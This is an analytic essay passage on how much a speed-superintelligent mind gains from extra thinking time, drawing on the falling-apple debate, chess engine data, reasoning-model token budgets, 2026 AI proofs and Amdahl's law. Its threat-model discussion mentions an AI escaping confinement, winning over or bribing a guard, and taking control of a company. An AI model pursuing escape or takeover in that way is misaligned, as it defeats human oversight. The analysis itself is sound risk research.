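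### Questions that need no new evidence

Some problems contain everything needed to solve them. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and the axioms of arithmetic determine what follows from them, so solving these problems takes more thinking but no more evidence.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary information theory describes these cases badly. In the classical theory, a fixed calculation can't add information to its input. Yet mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, and the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games given only the rules. The paper attributes this conflict to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so would see every consequence at once. An observer with limited power can gain usable information by computing.

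So a fast mind can still learn a lot within this limit in mathematics, programming and games with known rules. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent result in which AI systems proved, without any experiment, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because it took about 10,000 AI agents.

We have no axioms from which to deduce what a guard will do tomorrow or how a new drug will affect the liver. A fast mind can work out what its evidence implies about such questions, but then it has to get more evidence.

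### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky accepts that the available data limits how much a mind can learn. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and data unrelated to a question reveals nothing about it. But he thinks people wrongly assume that this limit is near what they can do themselves. He compares it to the limit on a supernova's power output, which is still far too high for a fireproof suit to protect someone.

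His best-known example concerns general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned ideally and watched a falling apple through a webcam would have the theory as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

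A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make Newtonian gravity very probable and general relativity reasonably probable. titotal agrees that the first few frames would reveal a lot. One image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, a second might show that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third might show that it is accelerating. After that the frames become repetitive, so the twenty-first adds almost nothing.

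The frames are also poor evidence about what causes the acceleration. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their mutual pull is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds, their mutual pull would move each apple about a nanometre. titotal's figure is a tenth of that, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement.

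Several other explanations fit the video equally well. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation needs an enormous unseen body below the picture, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with very heavy balls and shield it from air currents. The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get, and includes the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

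titotal ends with a trick. The post's pictures of an apple and of grass are both computer graphics, and the software that made them contains neither theory of gravity. Anyone who thought they had derived general relativity from those images would have been mistaken.

One of several readers who objected on LessWrong said that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default. The reader argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories both fit the apple's motion, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler, and Einstein's equations might look very natural to a mind that had spent lifetimes on the geometry of curved spaces. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, but accepted that general relativity is a natural next step for someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. A mind that had seen only three frames would not know those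 things. The same reader declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement.

Others thought titotal had looked for evidence in the wrong place. A real photograph has shadows, water droplets that bend light and slight colour fringes, which might reveal more about physics than the apple's fall does. titotal replied that a webcam records only three brightness values at each point, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. One commenter estimated that our basic physical theories would fit into less than a kilobyte, while the images contain megabytes of data. But explaining these particular pixels also requires a description of the camera, the planet and the apple, which another commenter pointed out would be much longer than the laws.

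I'm convinced by titotal's argument that the video frames could not confirm general relativity, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would come up with it as a hypothesis. That claim is almost trivial for an ideal reasoner, because a mind that considers every computable explanation has general relativity on its list before it sees anything. The frames matter only if they move the theory up that list.

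Suppose that general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than the rule that things fall with constant acceleration, and that both predict the frames equally well. The odds against general relativity then start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or much lower if the readers who find the theory simple are right. In either case, the frames don't change the odds.

For a human mind, the hard part is finding the right hypothesis to test. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* estimates that singling out one hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the choice feels like a hunch. On this view, Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick out his equations, and probably more than an ideal reasoner would have needed to be confident of them. Yudkowsky uses this to defend Einstein's certainty about general relativity before astronomers tested it in 1919. One reader replied that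 most theorists are sure of their theories and most are wrong, so Einstein might just have been lucky.

### An ideal reasoner is not a fast human

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the ideal reasoner, a person who thinks ten thousand times faster is still not an ideal reasoner. Genewein and colleagues note that no computer can run AIXI exactly, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

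If the only way to read an encrypted message is to try every key, an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing finds the key at once. A mind sped up a millionfold can try about 2²⁰ times as many keys as before in the same calendar time, which helps as much as already knowing 20 bits of a key that may have 128.

Yudkowsky also thinks our own civilization would come up with general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame. With a webcam that takes 30 frames a second, a single mind would have ten years per frame only at s = 9.5 billion. At s = 10,000, it would have about five and a half minutes. It could save the video and keep thinking, and ten subjective years would then take about nine hours. But Yudkowsky gives the ten years to a whole civilization, which can try many approaches at once.

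Machine learning offers a rough measurement of how much a learner can gain from fixed evidence with unlimited time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) limited language models to 200 million tokens of web text and estimated how well they could learn to predict other text with unlimited computing power. With standard methods, too many passes over the data or too large a model eventually made predictions worse, because the models fitted quirks of the sample. Much stronger safeguards against this let larger models keep improving, but only towards a limit. The estimated error at that limit was 3.43, which is about as uncertain as choosing among 31 equally likely tokens.

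That limit applied only to that method, though, and more could be learned from the same text. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27, or about 26 tokens. When Kim and colleagues used both more models and larger ones, they estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula for cases like this. It predicts that even with infinite computing, the lowest possible error on a finite dataset stays above what unlimited data would allow, and falls as the dataset grows.

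Training a network is not much like a person reflecting, so we can't use these figures to predict where a human would level off. But they make it plausible that a mind could think in its usual way for a thousand years and stop improving well short of what its evidence supports. It might then need a new method more than another thousand years. A single person would find the averaging trick hard to copy, because it depends on several learners starting fresh, and a person can't easily forget a first impression.

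Nobody knows how far below the ceiling humans are in general. Hutter doubts that we are anywhere near it but says he can't rule it out. If we were near it, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible, provided they took in information at about our rate.

In reality, a fast mind would also have far more than three frames to work with. It would start with a professional's knowledge and could read much of what people have published. titotal accepts that no real AI would be as short of data as the one in the post. How much it could learn by thinking longer would depend on how much the existing record implies that nobody has noticed yet. Einstein's work suggests that this can be a great deal. He took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to get from his first ideas about gravity to the final equations, relying mostly on facts physicists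 already knew. A mind as able as his, with the same knowledge, could have done eight years of thinking in seven hours at s = 10,000.

Some of the confirmation would have come just as quickly, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and the new equations gave the right amount. But others had attributed the drift to an undiscovered planet near the Sun, and ruling that out required telescopes. Measuring how the Sun bends starlight required a total eclipse, which came in May 1919. A mind at that speed would have waited about 35,000 subjective years for it after finding the equations.

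## Does more thinking time keep paying off?

Einstein arrived at general relativity after eight years of thinking about gravity, but even eighty years would not have helped someone who could never follow the mathematics. Vinge made this point with a sped-up dog. He doubted it would reach any human insight even in a thousand years of thinking, which would take less than nine hours at s = 1,000,000.

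*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that machine intelligence may never undergo runaway growth, partly because speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. A faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh, a computer scientist, adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. Hutter similarly says that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, even if nobody can say exactly why.

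The dog example is a good argument against confusing a speed superintelligence with a quality superintelligence. It is a weaker argument that a fast human mind couldn't outmaneuver people, because that mind already has a professional's training and its opponents are humans with the same limits. A fast dog might never play chess, but it would probably do well against other dogs. Although its legs would be no quicker, it would have plenty of time to decide how to respond when a rival turned toward a bone.

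The usual reply to the dog argument is that people, unlike dogs, accumulate knowledge and build tools that help them think. Walsh considers a version in which human intelligence is a tipping point, because only humans can build things that amplify their own intellect. He objects that this assumes its conclusion, since nobody knows whether we are clever enough to design a machine that could start a runaway. His objection is fair against people who predict a runaway, but a fast mind can benefit from accumulation without one. It can write down what it learns, prove a theorem and use it later, or write a program that does its arithmetic, whereas a dog would be able to do little more after a thousand years than after ten.

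It is less clear how far accumulation would take one mind working alone, because most of what any person knows came from other people. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *FormaTheoria* that about a hundred mathematicians built the proof over several decades. If each of them gave it thirty years, the total was 3,000 years of work, which a mind at s = 10,000 could do within four months. But nobody knows whether one mathematician could have finished the proof in 3,000 years. The hundred had different training and could check each other's work, yet a gap in one case stayed open for more than two decades after they announced the result.

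### What a thousandfold speedup buys

How much a mind gains from extra thinking time depends on the task. The table compares three patterns, counting the gain from the first doubling as one unit.

| Speedup factor s | Gain in proportion to time (s − 1) | Same gain from every doubling (log₂ s) | Each doubling adds half as much as the last (2 × (1 − 1/s)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 2.0 |
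| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 20 | 2.0 |

Work made up of many separate items, such as answering letters or checking invoices, is close to the first pattern until the items run out. In the middle pattern the gains never stop, but going from a thousandfold speedup to a millionfold one adds only as much as the first thousandfold did. Walsh uses the last pattern to describe a machine that keeps improving itself but never more than doubles its intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is more extreme, because a player who knows the perfect strategy gains nothing from further thought.

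Diminishing returns are therefore mostly a problem for a mind that keeps working on one question. A fast mind could move on to other questions, although it would presumably have started with the most valuable ones. Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that a deeper understanding of natural systems requires increasingly specialised knowledge. If so, the later questions would also be harder.

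Hutter points out that even a tiny advantage might decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second can decide a race, though he calls the analogy weak.

### Chess, one doubling at a time

Chess provides unusually clear measurements of the effect of thinking time, because a chess engine (a program that plays chess) can play a copy of itself that has more time. Elo points measure the difference in strength. If a draw counts as half a win, a player who is 100 points stronger should score 64 per cent, and one 200 points stronger should score 76 per cent.

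rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* reports a set of 35,750 games from 2021. The table shows how many points some of the engines gained from each doubling of their average time per move.

| Engine and approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 112 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 (3,650) | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 154 |
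| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 297 |
| Wasp 1.02 (2,900) | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 386 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 471 |

The gains mostly shrink as the engines get more time, and the strongest engines gain least. For Fruit, the weakest engine in the table, the gains hardly shrink.

A thousandfold speedup is about ten doublings, which would turn one second per move into about 17 minutes. The tests covered only the first four doublings, so the gains from the other six are a guess. If each of them gave Stockfish 14 another 24 points, its total gain would be 256 points. If the gains instead kept shrinking by about 14 per cent per doubling, their average rate so far, the total would be about 200. Stockfish would then score between 76 and 81 per cent against a copy of itself given one second per move, winning between half and two-thirds of the games and drawing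 nearly all the rest.

Under the same two guesses, Wasp would gain between 630 and 810 points from a thousand times as much thinking. Stockfish 14 is about 800 points stronger than Wasp, so Wasp might just catch up, or it might remain well behind. Even these estimates may be too high, since rebel13.nl calls ratings from games between copies of the same engine "imaginary".

Better methods can save a lot of this time. When the Stockfish project released version 17 of its chess engine, it said that users of version 14 could upgrade and analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, puts the difference at about six times in ten-second games but sixteen times in one-minute games, so the older engine needed a bigger time advantage when both engines had longer to think. If this holds outside chess, a fast mind would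 find it harder to make up for a worse method on problems that both sides consider at length.

The shrinking gains are partly an effect of how Elo treats draws. Laskos, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, quotes another member's finding that the gain per doubling falls much less if you leave draws out. The 2021 results give this some support. In the first doubling, the Stockfish with more time won about five games for each one it lost. That ratio fell to about two in the middle doublings but was above four in the last. The share of draws changed more clearly, rising from 84 to 89 per cent. Extra time still helped, but the opponent already played well enough to draw most games.

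People have often expected chess engines to reach the ceiling sooner than they did. In the 1990s, some predicted that every game would be a draw once engines looked 14 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. They were wrong, as rebel13.nl notes. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos extrapolated that extra time would stop helping one engine at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, but he then withdrew some of his more general statements. Stockfish 14 has a similar rating, though on a different list, and was still improving.

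### AI models that think for longer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which lets researchers vary thinking time outside games. Since the models think in tokens, a larger token budget works much like a larger s over the same calendar time.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. In its cybersecurity tests, about 8 per cent of the tasks took agents at least ten million tokens to solve, and some took up to fifty million. The success rate in these tests rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so AISI warns that even modest improvements on hard tasks require exponentially larger budgets.

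This is the middle pattern in the earlier table. Going from one million to ten million tokens is 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold speedup would be about ten, or three times as many. If the software result followed the same rule, performance would rise by about 75 per cent, though no model can score above full marks on a fixed test.

How much extra thinking helps depends heavily on whether a model can check its own work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra tokens help most when an agent can run its code or try out an attack, and hardly help when feedback is missing or late. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard token budget. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so better thinking and longer thinking seem to reinforce each other.

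The scoring makes long thinking look somewhat better than it would be in practice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that on most of the tests an agent got full credit if any of its submissions was right, so later mistakes could not lower its score. The paper's main curves also include runs in which the agents learned how each submission had scored. Vinge's prisoner would get no such feedback on a draft escape plan and might not get a second attempt.

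Several studies of smaller models suggest that thinking for too long can make their answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked when models changed their answers and found that they sometimes abandoned correct ones as they kept reasoning. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy at first rises with the length of reasoning, then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive.

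*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) offers a more reassuring explanation for much of the decline. In its tests, accuracy among the attempts still in progress fell after about 2,000 tokens, even though those attempts were getting better. Further thinking raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20 points in one with 7 billion. But the attempts that finished early were more often correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points in the smaller model and 24.4 in the larger. Similarly, when the best students hand in an exam early, the average among those still in the room falls, even if everyone who stays is improving their answers.

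Thinking longer can still fail if a problem is beyond the model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that their accuracy soon levelled off on school mathematics but kept rising for much longer on competition problems and hard science questions. It concludes that extra computing can't make a model solve a problem beyond its "fundamental deductive horizon". This is close to the dog argument, though failing within a given computing budget doesn't prove that a model would also fail with a larger one.

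*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four models from one family up to 50 million tokens to pack puzzle pieces. The larger models reached their plateau earlier, though they did not improve faster per token. They were also more consistent, with the gap between the best result and a typical one falling from 0.184 for the smallest model to 0.024 for the largest, so the small models depended more on several tries. A lone fast mind could make several attempts in a row but, as with the averaging trick, would struggle to start each one fresh.

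### What produced the big proofs of 2026?

Mathematics should suit a fast mind better than almost any other work, because the mind can check its own proofs and needs little from outside. The largest recent results show that a huge amount of thinking can yield progress in a few days, but most of that thinking happened in parallel.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) details the proof mentioned earlier that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. About 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first one started, using about 130 billion tokens. If all of them ran the whole time, each produced about 41 tokens a second, or 16 times the output of a fast typist. Compared with the output of one fast typist, about thirteen doublings came from the number of agents and only four from their speed.

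At the same rate, one agent would have needed a hundred years to write as much. To finish in 88 hours, it would have had to run 10,000 times faster. It might not have needed all 130 billion tokens, since OpenAI had groups of agents try different approaches and many of those approaches presumably led nowhere. But a lone agent might also have spent decades on one of the dead ends.

A single mind could more easily have reached an earlier result from the same project. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that a simpler set of equations, for fluids without friction, can also break down. That is about 5,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about seven months, or three weeks if it were ten times as fast.

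Neither result separates the effect of speed from the quality of the thinking. OpenAI used an internal model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and during the run replaced it with a version that had been trained further. OpenAI does not report whether a weaker model would have found the proof with more time.

People also helped. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians directing the agents. When the frictionless result came in, the team moved agents from other problems and gave them that result to build on. It later collected each group's most useful ideas and shared them with the other groups. The agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet. According to Scientific American, two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had already realised that the outside force in the equations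 might be a way to break them, and the OpenAI proof uses such a force.

The other big case is the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company translated the whole proof, about 15,000 pages, into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The translation took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code, about 21 lines a second. Dozens of agents did the work under the direction of engineers and mathematicians. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the plan that the agents were given at the start.

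Translating a proof is also different from discovering one, because the published proof already contains most of the ideas. The agents had to deal with 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, one of which required proving a theorem in a different way. But the project is mainly evidence that AI can do an enormous amount of careful work.

Nie and colleagues provide a better estimate of how much the number of agents mattered. Their system translated a large part of the same classification in about seven months. On the theorems they tested, working in parallel was 4.2 times faster than working in sequence. If that held for the whole project, working in sequence would have taken about two and a half years. A human team had needed six years for just one of the theorems involved. So the agents might well have beaten the human team without working in parallel, although they could use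 a large library of checked mathematics that did not exist when the human team started.

Part of the work had to happen in order. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the finished proof contains 30,298 statements and that the longest chain of dependencies is 458 levels deep. If every statement took an hour and had to wait for the ones it relied on, even an unlimited number of agents would need at least 458 hours, but one agent at s = 1,000 could do all 30,298 in about 30 hours. In practice, Lean lets an agent assume an earlier result and prove it later, so long chains delay a team less than this suggests. Serial speed matters more in discovery, where researchers often need one result before they know what to ask next.

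### How long can a mind keep going?

All this assumes that the mind can use its thousandth year as well as its first. Vinge guesses that it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be 57,500 subjective years at s = 1,000,000 and 575 at s = 10,000. He is less optimistic elsewhere in the same essay, where he writes that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At s = 1,000,000, three thousand years would pass in 26 hours of outside time.

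Both figures are guesses, and no human has lived long enough to test them. Even if we assume that the mind stays sane and motivated, it could forget why it had rejected a plan two centuries earlier.

AI agents don't get tired or bored as people do, but they do forget. A model can take in only limited text at once, so on a long job it has to summarise its earlier work to make room. Han reports that the longest single run in Nie and colleagues' project lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of these summaries. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run of about eleven days in August 2026 in which a team of agents, rather than a single agent, produced a complete, checked proof of the theorem.

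These are impressive stretches for AI but short for a fast mind. At 16 times the speed of a typist, an AI experiences about five subjective months in nine days. A mind at s = 10,000 would get through the same five months in about 21 minutes.

Longer projects have needed a lot of outside support. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes agents translating a difficult proof from March to June 2026. They ran into missing results, repeated errors and theorems whose wording had changed along the way. Changed wording is especially dangerous because the computer checking the proof may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In response, the developers kept the original paper, plan, open tasks and review history in one shared record. When Nie and colleagues tried a small test without review, only six of ten translations had the right meaning.

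Small errors matter more in a long chain of reasoning. If each step has an independent chance p of going wrong unnoticed, the chance that all n steps are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A chain of 458 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing no errors if one step in a thousand goes wrong, but only a 1 per cent chance if one in a hundred does. The proof checker Lean catches most such errors in mathematical proofs, which is a large part of why agents can work on a proof for weeks. It can't check a plan to win over a guard or take control of a company.

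A lone fast mind could keep notes and review its own work. At s = 10,000, it could put a plan away for a subjective year and reread it after 53 minutes of clock time. Rereading would probably catch some mistakes, as it does for writers who set a draft aside. The mind would be less likely to catch errors that came from its own habits of thought, because it would reread the plan with those same habits.

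## How far does waiting for experiments hold a fast mind back?

Rereading a plan can't catch every mistake, because some appear only when someone tries the plan out. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2008 essay *Thinkism* that the need to try things out would stop even a very clever machine from transforming the world overnight. He predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He was answering people who expected such an AI to solve protein folding within hours, email orders to laboratories that make proteins, and have the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later.

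Kelly called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His main counterexamples are cancer and ageing. In his view, nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper, because researchers haven't yet collected enough of the right data. Collecting it requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer could simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, which don't speed up.

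These waits would be very long for a fast mind. Human cells growing in a dish take about a day to divide, or about 27 subjective years at s = 10,000. A cancer trial that follows patients for five years would last 50,000 subjective years. The Large Hadron Collider took nearly fourteen years from approval to first beam, or almost 140,000 subjective years.

Kelly had in mind a machine cleverer than people. His objection applies at least as strongly to a mind that is only faster, because it is no better than a person at guessing what an experiment would show.

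Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence far more seriously than Kelly did, but they include "real time" among its fundamental limits. If nobody can simulate a system precisely enough, experiments on it have to run at the pace of the physical world. Their examples of such systems are the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Building things also takes time, and so do large simulations unless the computer running them speeds up along with the mind.

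Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery and hoped the speedup would be significant, so the disagreement is about how much faster research could go.

### What a fixed wait does to the gain

Suppose a project takes a person T hours in all. A share f of that time goes on thinking, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments, deliveries and other people. If thinking becomes s times faster and the waiting stays the same, the new total is

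(1 − f) × T + f × T / s

Dividing T by this gives the speedup of the whole project:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up computers less than people hoped. As s grows, f / s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup approaches 1 / (1 − f).

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Speedup at s = 10 | Speedup at s = 1,000 | Speedup at s = 10,000 | Highest possible speedup | Ten-year project at s = 10,000 |
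|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 37 days |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 | 4 days |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed. Raising the thinking speedup, s, from 10 to 10,000 shortens such a ten-year project only from five and a half years to about five. Higher speeds help more when nearly all the time is spent thinking, as in mathematics.

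*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with a shopping trip. Someone spends three hours buying groceries, two travelling on horseback and one choosing items in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 1.2 hours, which makes the trip only two and a half times as fast. With an infinitely fast car, the trip would still take an hour. The travel stands for thinking and the hour in the shop for experiments.

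Amdahl's law may even overstate how much a fast mind gains, because it assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. Researchers often write up one experiment while the next one runs. Speeding up work that already fits within the waiting time doesn't make the project finish sooner.

### Making the wait shorter

Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast mind can use its extra thinking time to reduce the need for tests, so the hour in the shop isn't fixed.

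To see how, take the earlier sum of thinking time and action time, H / s + A, and suppose that the action consists of n rounds of tests. Each round takes τ hours, and each has to wait for the results of the round before. Then

total time = H / s + n × τ

A mind with plenty of time to think may find ways to reduce n or τ. *If Anyone Builds It* lists six, which amount to replacing tests, shortening them, running them in parallel, or making a plan that works whatever the results would have been.

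A mind can skip a test if it realises that earlier observations contain the answer. It can also use a simulation, as when AI systems learn to control robots without touching a real one. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people have often had everything they needed for an invention long before anyone thought of it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. A mind can avoid new experiments in these ways only when the existing evidence settles the question, because more thought can't increase what that evidence supports.

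If the mind does need a test, it can look for a quicker one that is just as reliable, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the mind ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug the mind wants to try, instead of sending a laboratory one order after another. They also imagine a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so the mind needn't wait for people to walk around a laboratory. *Think Twice* suggests making experiments smaller. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber.

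Shrinking an experiment makes it faster, but often by a smaller factor than the reduction in size. A fall from the top of the tower, about 56 metres up, takes 3.4 seconds, while a fall of one millimetre takes 0.014 seconds. The drop is 56,000 times shorter but only about 240 times faster. Researchers can't speed up tests on mice or patients this way, because they can't shrink the subjects.

Running tests side by side can save much more time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus, and each test takes a day. Halving the group after every result, as in the search for the faulty machine part, takes up to ten days. But a laboratory could give each sample a different ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools on the first morning. The first pool contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The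 next day, the ten results give the infected sample's number, with a 1 for each positive pool and a 0 for each negative one. The laboratory still runs ten tests, but it waits one day instead of up to ten.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two ways a fast mind could spend less time waiting for experiments. It could run many quick but unreliable tests at once. If each test is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of fifteen tests is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The mind could also run several complicated tests together and untangle the results afterwards, since it would have plenty of time to think.

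Laboratories already run many small tests at once. *Think Twice* describes a drug-screening machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A fast mind gains an advantage only from methods its human rivals don't use, either because nobody has thought of them or because they would take a person too long to work out.

The last method is to skip the test and prepare for every likely answer. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest taking the ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever is right. Vinge's prisoner, who can't tell whether the back gate is locked, might climb over the wall instead. If no single plan covers every case, the mind needs more than one, and the number of cases doubles with each unanswered yes-or-no question. Ten such questions leave 1,024 combinations. A mind at s = 10,000 could spend a subjective year on each of them in 37 days,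 but building 1,024 different devices would be harder.

Together, these methods can matter more than the speedup itself. Suppose a project needs two years of thinking and 26 two-week rounds of tests, or three years in all. At s = 10,000 the thinking takes less than two hours, but the tests still take a year, so the project is only about three times as fast. If the mind finds a way to get the same results from five two-day rounds, the tests take ten days. Even if working this out takes a subjective century, that adds less than four days. The project then takes just under two weeks, about 80 times as fast as the original.

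I think this is a good reply to anyone who treats the share of time spent waiting as fixed, but it doesn't show that every wait can shrink that much. To learn whether a drug still works after five years, someone normally has to wait five years. A mind might find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that predicts the result. But unless past trials recorded both the sign and the result, checking that the sign is reliable would also take five years.

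It seems that research can go faster than it usually does. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation went three or four times as fast during the Second World War as before it, though it calls the figure subjective. Cells grew and chemicals reacted no faster in 1943 than in 1938. But governments achieved this speedup with more money and more scientists, and faster thinking alone provides neither.

### A genome, an eclipse and a folded protein

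Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people who noticed bottlenecks and removed them. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, planners expected the project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If "most" means more than half, they mapped it at least five and a half times as fast in those two years as in the eleven before.

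That is a large improvement, but the project needed its first eleven years to reach that speed, and overall it took only 13 per cent less time than planned. It also left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mainly long repetitive stretches. Researchers didn't complete those until 2022, using machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA. A fast mind might have designed such machines sooner, but someone would still have had to build and test them.

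The second example is the 1919 solar eclipse that confirmed general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for this test at eight years and argue that it held up no real scientific progress. In their view, careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that Einstein was right. Scientists give a theory less credit for explaining facts that were already known, because it is easy to fit a theory to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good reasoner wouldn't need this rule. But a mind that is merely fast might still need it, because it would have the same biases as a person.

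The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for how much the Sun should bend light. It was half the figure he derived from his final equations in 1915. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to photograph an eclipse in August 1914, but war broke out and Russia detained them. If they had succeeded, they would have found about twice as much bending as he then predicted. Einstein corrected the error by further thinking before anyone had measured the bending, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who trusted the theory without a test in 1914 would have accepted a figure half the correct size.

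They also argue that a fast-thinking civilization could have found quicker tests. For example, it could have checked the theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. But in 1915 nobody had satellites or accurate enough clocks, and people took more than forty years to develop both, so the quick test would have come only after a much longer wait for the equipment.

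Their better point is that physicists didn't much need the answer. They could work out the theory's consequences while they waited, and within a few months Karl Schwarzschild had found the solution that later physicists recognised as a black hole. Waiting holds a fast mind back little when its next step doesn't depend on the result, but far more when it has to know whether a drug is poisonous or whether a guard will take a bribe.

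Protein folding, which Kelly's opponents expected an AI to solve within hours, has since become the best example of computation replacing laboratory work. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one.

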